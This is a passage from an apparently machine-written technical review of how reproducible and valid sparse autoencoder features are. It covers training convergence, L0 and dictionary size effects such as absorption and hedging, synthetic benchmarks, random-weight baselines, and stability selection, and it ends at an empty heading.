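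Two runs may disagree because neither has finished training, and reconstruction error is a poor way to tell when training is finished. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026, also listed there as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*) compares every agreement score with its own random baseline. When computing time was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between different runs' atoms was still within 1.5% of the baseline. Longer training made the atoms more similar across runs, but agreement in activations and functional effects lagged behind.

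Liu measured this delay in the 128-dimensional network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. On a layer of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of quite different sizes all reached similarities of 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level after enough training. With shorter training, agreement had seemed to break down beyond a certain dictionary size.

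An early score can also be too high. Some training procedures restart dead latents, and in Liu's experiment this raised the similarity to 0.89 at the 10th pass, but the similarity later fell below that of runs without restarts. A researcher who stopped at the 10th pass would have reported high agreement that came from the restarts rather than from learned features.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed the strict test rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Reconstruction needed far less data. Even with 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Their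 scores differed by an average of 0.007 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Most latents had a recognisable counterpart before the paired directions matched closely. At 5 million tokens, pairing by atom and pairing by encoder already gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but the average similarity between paired atoms was only 0.45.

We can't tell from the 29% how far the SAE still was from a full match, because Ghosh and colleagues do not report how well two 500-million-token runs with different seeds agree. Their runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs they list, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With over 16,000 latents, this would be very unlikely if the initial weights had been different. Runs with different seeds might therefore agree less than these figures suggest. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar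 concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed. The shared seed probably helped other researchers match latents between layers.

More data cannot remove every difference between the features that SAEs learn. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow, but only if all the best solutions share those features (identifiability) and training finds a best solution. The second condition fails if training stops in a local minimum.

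Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their main experiment with training budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising slowly at the end, so some latents between the two groups might become stable with more training.

In Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia runs, 35% of the latents appeared in only one run. Short training is unlikely to be the reason, since the runs used 8 billion tokens. Their stricter matching rule and larger dictionary probably explain part of the difference from 8%. By contrast, agreement between Song and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs was still rising when training ended at 500 million tokens, so their score of 0.77 probably understates how well those SAEs can agree.

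## How penalty strength and dictionary size change the features

Researchers who compare seeds usually keep the other settings fixed, including the penalty strength λ (or the limit k on active latents) and the number of latents in the dictionary. Changing those settings can change the features even with the same seed.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one active. When k is 1, only the nine-latent dictionary can rebuild every input, so a dictionary limited to six latents needs a k of at least 2. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular,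 an L1 penalty also favours the nine combinations, for the same reason that it favours merged atoms. The settings therefore determine whether "blue square" counts as one feature or two, even for the same inputs.

### When too few latents may be active

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested what happens when an SAE's L0 differs from the true number of active features. Their smallest dataset had five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature tended to be active with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

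A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Another SAE started at this correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK limits only the average L0. Training moved it away from the correct solution, and the atoms for four of the features each picked up some of the fifth, shared feature. When the shared feature was negatively correlated with the others, each atom picked up a negative amount of it. The paper suggests that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature.

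A two-feature case shows why training prefers the wrong atoms. Suppose only one latent may be active, and "animal" occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with "dog" on another 40%. With one correct atom for each feature, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that tilting the "animal" atom towards "dog", in a ratio of six to four, lowers the error to 0.15. Moving the "dog" atom instead, to halfway between the two features like the merged atom described earlier, eliminates the error.

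They also prove a general version for TopK SAEs. If some inputs have more than k active features, tilting some atom slightly always reduces the error, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. The proof implies that any two features that sometimes occur together will mix, whether or not they are correlated. In the five-feature experiment, however, uncorrelated features did not mix. The difference probably comes from the bias, a constant vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction, which the SAE in the proof lacks. With a bias, the SAE can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction, so mixing helps only when the features are correlated.

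A larger dataset had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE again learned the features exactly when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 18, some atoms were mixed but many were still correct, whereas at 5 every atom was affected. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the correct features and held to the same average L0. Researchers often compare types of SAE by their reconstruction error at the same L0, which here would have ranked the wrong dictionary above the correct one.

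Training with too low an L0 can also leave errors that persist after the L0 is corrected. When the L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 during training, many of the SAE's atoms remained wrong, whereas an SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 still learned the correct features.

### Searching for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for signs of mixing in the dictionary. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. Two atoms that have both picked up part of the same third feature become more similar, so mixing should raise the average. In the 50-feature data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

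Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average similarity rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used a few latents to recognise a concept also did best near an L0 of 200, across more than 100 tasks. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low.

The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the right one. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. On another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. With only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, it fell from 11 to about 7.6, and the atoms were still partly mixed at that value.

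The argument also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. If a language model stores "dog" and "wolf" in similar directions, the dictionary with the least similar atoms would be wrong. The classification tasks don't rely on this assumption, but they test whether latents match human categories, which may not be the features the model uses.

### Splitting and absorption in larger dictionaries

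Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* gives an example from Gemma Scope, where one latent responds to tokens that begin with a capital "L" and another to those that begin with a lowercase "l". A smaller dictionary might have a single latent for both. Splitting is not necessarily a problem, because the two latents are easy to find and the finer distinction may be useful.

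Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that responds to most words starting with "S" but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" is active instead, and its atom contains some of the "starts with S" direction. That component is only about a fifth as large as in the main latent's atom, but the "short" latent's activation is about five times as large, so the contribution is similar. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but it had little effect once the researchers had removed the "S" component from the latent.

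This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty because one active latent represents both features, just as a merged atom does for "animal" and "dog". It can arise even when the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. In a small synthetic test, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The general latent had an activation of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone but only 0.67 when both occurred.

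Absorption appeared in every SAE that the researchers tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and became more common with more latents and with a lower L0. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The information about each first letter was spread over three latents on average. The absorption rate was 0.49, so for about half of the tokens whose first letter a classifier could read from the model's activations, the letter's own latents were off and a more specific latent carried the letter. Someone who used a latent with this problem to detect a concept would miss many cases without any warning.

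### Hedging in smaller dictionaries

A smaller dictionary leads to a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when there are fewer latents than features, a latent mixes its own feature with correlated features.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and "animal" occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with "dog" on 10%. If the latent's atom points exactly along "animal", the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it about 17° towards "dog" lowers the error to 0.07, because the total error falls more on the inputs with "dog" than it rises on the others. Since the tilt lowers the reconstruction loss, removing the sparsity penalty would not prevent it.

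A stronger sparsity penalty can sometimes stop an SAE from mixing correlated features. When Chanin and colleagues made two features positively correlated but let each occur alone, an SAE trained with λ = 0.001 mixed them and one trained with λ = 0.1 did not. Mixing makes the first feature's latent also respond when the second feature occurs alone, and this extra activity adds more to the loss when λ is larger. The penalty made no difference when the second feature occurred only with the first, or when the features were negatively correlated, because mixing did not make the latent active more often.

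One study estimated hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old atom had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the atom should lose that part. The study measured hedging as the old atoms' shift along the new ones, minus the shift expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined as dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. Shrinking the dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

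### Whether any size gives basic units

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, by which they mean features that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by moving latents into it from a larger one. The experiments used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding a latent usually reduced the reconstruction error if no atom in the smaller SAE had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the new latent's atom. If one did, adding the latent usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. In those cases, the old latents were replaced with their counterparts from the larger SAE. Adding and replacing latents in this way turned a 768-latent SAE step by step into one with 12,288, and both kinds of step improved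 the reconstruction on average.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the SAE with 768 latents. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary is incomplete. But size may not explain all 657, because two SAEs of the same size with different seeds also contain latents that do not match.

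To test whether latents can be broken down, researchers trained a second SAE on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each atom from about four of them. It rebuilt the atom for Albert Einstein from meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

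The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often combinations of simpler ones, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The rest might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists. GPT-2 could have a separate feature for Einstein that merely points in a similar direction to related features. The parts might also change with the meta-SAE's own dictionary size and sparsity.

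### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues avoid choosing one dictionary size by using a Matryoshka SAE, which nests several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the input on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors at all five sizes.

Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption, where a general latent stops responding to inputs that a more specific latent covers. In an ordinary SAE trained on a model of children's stories, a latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" when a larger dictionary included a latent just for that name. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general latent belongs to the smaller dictionaries, which have to reconstruct "Lily" without the specific latent, so their error would rise if the general latent stayed off.

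With an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, the results were as follows.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues argue from these results that the problems of large dictionaries come from the training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs.

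Chanin and colleagues object that the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are themselves small SAEs, so they suffer from hedging. Giving the levels different weights in the loss can balance hedging against absorption, but both errors remain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that latents within one level can still be redundant or combine several concepts.

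Nesting also does not determine which λ to use. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a model in which a specific feature consists of its general feature plus a perpendicular part of size α. The argument assumes that the first latent has already learned the general feature. Activating a latent for the specific part then reduces the squared error by α², so under a penalty of λ per active latent, it lowers the total loss only if λ is below α². With α = 0.5, for example, the specific feature appears at λ = 0.2 but not at λ = 0.3.

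### Fewer latents return as k grows

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured how k affects agreement between seeds. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each k and a billion tokens per run. They counted a latent as stable if each of the other two runs had an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own.

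| k | Stable latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.17% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% |

Dead latents, which never activate, explain only part of the collapse at k = 256. About 16% of the latents that still activated reasonably often were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the fixed threshold of 0.7 with one based on the similarities within each dictionary. This raised the share of matches at k = 256 to between 12.6% and 15%, compared with at least 65.7% at the two lower settings.

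They don't identify the cause. It may be that a limit of 256 active latents hardly restricts an SAE whose inputs have only 512 dimensions. If 512 latents could be active, almost any dictionary of this size could in principle reconstruct every input, so the limit would not steer training toward any particular one.

Runs with different seeds learn more similar features when k is low, but these may be the wrong features. When k is below the true L0, atoms that mix features give a lower reconstruction loss, and the mixtures are much the same whatever the seed. A researcher who chose k by stability alone would therefore tend towards the low values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn against.

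Lim and colleagues also tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in other runs. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In pairs of one stable and one unstable latent at k = 64, the stable one had the higher crowding score 82% of the time, while ranking by how often a latent is active put the stable one higher 61% of the time. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to place the atoms.

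Latents in crowded regions do return across runs, at least when all runs see the data in the same order, as they did here. Another atom could happen to lie close enough to look like a match, but the matched latents were also active on similar inputs. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. In the most crowded regions, the correlation between matched pairs was higher, at 0.95.

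Latents in crowded regions may still not be basic units. Splitting and absorption produce families of specific latents that share a general direction, such as latents for words that start with the same letter, and these families would form crowded regions. If every run splits a concept the same way, the resulting latents will be stable across runs. Lim and colleagues do not test whether this explains their result.

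### What a plateau over penalty strengths shows

Researchers often vary λ and report that the result hardly changes over a wide range. How to interpret this depends on what stayed the same.

Jacquier and colleagues found that their penalties made latents easier to interpret over a broad range of penalty strengths λ, with little change in reconstruction. But average interpretability scores can stay the same while individual latents change, so this result doesn't show whether the same features appear at each λ.

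When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on their 50-feature data, however, the number of active latents (L0) stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ. Such a plateau might help locate the right L0 in real data, but it would not show that the active latents are the right ones. More than one number of latents can also be informative. In the Kondo study, a stronger penalty left two meaningful latents for data with three parameters.

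A λ sweep is most informative when the same units survive at every value, as in TetrisCNN's. This rules out a finely tuned λ as the cause of the selection, but choices held fixed during the sweep, such as TetrisCNN's bias toward small patterns, could still have influenced it.

A wrong variable can also stay selected across a range of λ, as the irrelevant candidate did in the earlier lasso example. A researcher who tried only the values of λ that selected it alone would have seen the same selection every time.

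## Tests against known features and random baselines

A sweep over λ only compares SAEs with one another, and they may all be wrong in the same way. Researchers can measure recovery directly only on synthetic data, where they choose the true features.

These data suit SAEs well, because every feature is a direction and only a few are active at once. An SAE that fails here is unlikely to do better on a language model. Success here is weaker evidence about how an SAE will do on a language model, which may represent information differently.

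### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that earlier synthetic tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. Their own test had 32 times as many, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active per input. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the dictionary size and sparsity matched the data exactly. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some atom was above 0.8.

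When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Those three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance.

Ambiguous codes can't explain this failure. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so by the spark rule an input with 20 active features has no other code with 20 or fewer. TopK's success also shows that training can find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions than the softer limits of the other types, but they do not test this.

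In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not show that TopK had recovered about five times as many true features as the others.

The SAEs found almost only the most common features, which makes the low percentages less worrying. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK therefore had correct atoms for nearly all of this activity but still left 29% of the variance unexplained.

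The encoder is a likely cause. If it measured each feature by the input's component along the true direction, an active feature of size 1 in the equal-frequency data would give a reading of about 1. Interference from the 20 active features would give the inactive ones readings too, typically about 0.45 in size, and roughly 40 of the 3,180 would exceed 1 by chance. Keeping the 20 highest readings would then select many wrong features even with a perfect dictionary.

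### What this implies for an L1 penalty

Korznikov and colleagues did not test a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty here. If TopK succeeded because of its fixed limit on each input, an L1 SAE should do badly, since it has no such limit. But the L1 penalty also acts on the size of activations, which the other types do not constrain. In Delisle and Tan's comparison of seeds, ReLU SAEs with this penalty behaved very differently from the rest, so BatchTopK's failure is weak evidence of how they would do in this test.

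An easier test shows that an L1 penalty can work. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They trained ReLU SAEs with values of λ from 0.001 to 100. Given enough latents, the SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, but only in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of λ. Finding that zone required knowing the true features. Plascencia's L1 SAEs, trained on data with nested features and four times as many features as dimensions, never recovered the full set. We cannot safely assume that an L1 SAE would succeed with 32 times as many features as dimensions.

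### Adding hierarchy and correlation

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' data were independent, so they lacked the relationships that cause absorption and hedging. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes these relationships in a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active per input.

To generate an input, the program draws a number for each feature from a normal distribution, with slight correlations between features. A feature switches on if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often the feature occurs. Features with correlated numbers therefore tend to occur together.

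The program then applies a hierarchy that arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child switches off if its parent is off, and if several siblings are on, only one stays on. For example, "dog" can occur only with "animal" and never with its sibling "bird". A child's activation also grows with its parent's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, assuming that a language model has more features than any SAE has latents. They scored each latent as a detector of the feature its atom matched best. The score, F1, combines the share of the latent's activations that were correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, averaged about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged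 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information that the SAEs missed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested 35 SAEs on the same benchmark and found that the average similarity between atoms and their matched true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the inputs best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Feature directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, which gives a flexible encoder more ways to fit an input with the wrong latents.

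SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on every measure when the features formed a hierarchy of up to six levels. But when the features' activations varied widely in size, the atoms of these SAEs matched the true features better than those of any other type of SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain this result.

An SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features can lower its loss by mixing features, so these scores do not show that a larger SAE would fail. The ranking of SAE types is also uncertain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the benchmark, TopK SAEs matched the true features best and Matryoshka SAEs matched them worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included TopK SAEs, and the two teams used different similarity scores and training settings.

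### Which benchmarks track recovery

Synthetic data can also show whether the benchmarks people use on language models measure recovery. Chanin scored the 35 SAEs on several benchmarks and compared each resulting ranking with the ranking by similarity to the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means they have opposite orders.

Sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from a few latents, did best, with a correlation with recovery of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks whose features were common enough for the SAEs to learn. But it could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, probes on almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs varied widely in how well their atoms matched the known features.

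Two other benchmarks remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for related concepts intact. At the standard setting of ten latents, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Its correlation with recovery was 0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with ten, an artificial SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Nelson and colleagues' more stable SAEs scored lower on a test of this kind, but this is therefore weak evidence against them.

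Chanin could not check two popular benchmarks against known features, because they need real text or a real model. One is automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and a second model uses the description to predict when the latent will be active. The other, RAVEL, transfers latent values from one word to another. For example, it transfers values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. Its score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

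Chanin instead damaged an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B and measured how far the scores fell. One version had its atoms shuffled, so each latent was active on the same inputs but added the wrong direction to the output. The other had random weights and the same L0 as the original.

| SAE | Interpretability | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled atoms | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
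| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, so a high score on either is no evidence that the atoms point in the right directions. The scores for random weights also show how well an SAE can do without training.

### Freezing parts of an SAE at random

Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values. If such an SAE scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is not evidence that training found the right values for that part. They used three baselines:

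- The frozen decoder keeps its atoms at random directions and trains only the encoder. If it matches the full SAE, the score does not show that the SAE learned its atoms.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, and trains the activation thresholds and the atoms. If it matches, the score does not show that the SAE learned which inputs should activate each latent.
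- The soft-frozen decoder lets the atoms move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If it matches, the score does not show that atoms have to move far from their starting points.

The random baselines reportedly matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). In the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, no single baseline did this well on all three measures.

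| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's atoms to vary in the same directions as the real activations, so the atoms are not entirely random. When the atoms were drawn uniformly from all directions, the decoder explained only 43% of the variance.

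Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Most of the baselines therefore did not match the fully trained SAEs, although many of the gaps were small for SAEs with a random part.

An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 on the editing test, because it never changes the intended attribute and always preserves the others. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so on that model the test hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a failed one.

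### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the most competitive baseline on reconstruction and editing, but it is also the least random. Each atom must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37°. It can therefore combine 0.8 times its starting direction with 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, and so reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

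Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any atom, meaning a similarity of at least 0.8, is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match with a single atom, but several atoms can still represent the feature together. If ten atoms each move as far towards it as the limit allows, their random parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a similarity of 0.92 with the feature. The encoder can also learn without restriction.

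This baseline shows that an SAE can score well even when its individual atoms are mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues consider this a serious problem because researchers usually label latents and intervene on them one at a time. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637.

Comparing runs with different seeds would probably reveal such an SAE. If atoms from two runs started in unrelated directions and moved as far towards the same feature as such an SAE allows, their similarity would be only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, about 75% of latents passed that threshold, so most of those atoms must have moved further from their starting points.

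Korznikov and colleagues found that atoms move little early in training. After 5% of the training steps, most atoms in one JumpReLU SAE were still close to where they began, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. This fits Liu's finding that reconstruction levels off long before different runs converge on similar atoms.

### SAEs on language models with random weights

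Another kind of baseline randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. The same language model then judged, from the description alone, whether marked words in a text activated the latent.

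The larger models scored similarly with trained and random weights, but the smallest model scored higher when trained, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer models. In a control experiment that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that the readable latents come from the input words. In a randomized model, a word such as "small" still enters as the same vector each time, so a latent in a later layer can detect it. Heap and colleagues found such a latent in the 12th layer of a randomized Pythia model.

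These SAEs may still have recovered real features, because a random network keeps structure from its input. Suppose the input is Dz, where z is a sparse set of activations and D contains the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse activations but new directions. An SAE that finds z has found real features of the text, although the network did not learn them.

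Heap and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but they also found signs that random networks create sparse structure. They passed data generated from sparse features through a small random network, then did the same with Gaussian noise. SAEs could represent the sparse-feature data much more sparsely than the noise before the network, but the difference was small afterwards. Some of what an SAE finds may therefore come from the network's architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

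Measuring how widely each latent's activations were spread over different words still distinguished trained models from random ones. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers. In the randomized models, latents tended to respond to one or a few words, and those that responded to more words usually had less accurate descriptions. Only the trained models had latents with accurate descriptions that responded to many different words.

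### What reconstruction and readable descriptions are worth

Good reconstruction is evidence that an SAE's latents together can represent the activations. The reconstruction score also separates trained SAEs from partly random ones better than the other scores do. But it is weak evidence that individual latents are true features, because SAEs with the same reconstruction score on the synthetic data differed widely in how many features they recovered.

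A readable description is evidence that a latent responds to something consistent in the text. How much it reveals about the language model depends on what it describes. A latent for a single word could come from the input alone, but a latent that responds to many different words with a shared meaning is harder to explain unless the model has learned something. Even then, the description only covers when the latent is active, and the latent's atom may not be a direction that the model uses.

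## Evidence that a selected feature is more than a convenient choice

Stronger evidence than good reconstruction or a readable description comes from a check that a merely convenient feature would probably fail.

### Refitting on half of the data

A sparsity penalty may select a variable only because of chance patterns in one dataset. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, test for this by running the lasso, or another selection method, on about 100 random halves of the data. They keep the variables selected in a large share of the runs, with a cutoff usually between 60% and 90%.

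They tested the method on 4,088 gene measurements from 115 samples of a bacterium, where the task was to predict vitamin production. They first shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so that any relation between the shuffled genes and the outcome was due to chance. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty tuned for prediction, selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by how often the runs selected them, the top four were all unshuffled.

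The method also limits the expected number of false selections. If there are p candidates, an average run selects q of them and the cutoff is π, the expected number is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

For p = 1,000 candidates, q = 28 selections per run and a cutoff of π = 0.9, the bound on the expected number of irrelevant candidates selected is about one. The bound comes from splitting the data into two halves. An irrelevant candidate that is selected in a run with probability q/p is selected in both halves with probability (q/p)². To appear in a share π of all runs, it has to be selected in both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. The chance of that is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and adding this up over the p candidates gives the bound.

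The bound assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant candidates are equally likely to be selected. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by drawing pairs of subsamples that don't overlap. However, their bound covers only variables that the method seldom chooses, whether or not they are irrelevant, so it doesn't cover a wrong variable that the method chooses every time. In the outbreak example, the method would choose smell from any half of the districts, just as it does from all of them.

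Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso can expose some consistent mistakes by raising the penalty on a random subset of variables in each run. In the earlier example, the ordinary lasso always selected the irrelevant x₃ under a weak penalty, because its task gradient of 1.2λ exceeded λ. If each run instead doubles each variable's penalty with probability one half, there are eight equally likely combinations. When only the penalty on x₃ doubles, its gradient is too small and x₃ is left out. Overall, x₃ is selected under five of the eight combinations, while the relevant x₁ and x₂ are selected under all eight, so a 90% cutoff removes x₃. Randomising the penalties would not remove smell, because it does predict outbreaks better than the water test.

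The bound is also of little use for a short list of candidates. If a bottleneck keeps three of five branches in every run, as TetrisCNN did on the XY data, the bound at a 90% cutoff allows 2.25 false selections. For SAEs, latents from different runs must also be matched before counting how often each one returns. The pooled GPT-2 dictionary relied on such counts, but without a bound on false selections.

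### When near-copies split the vote

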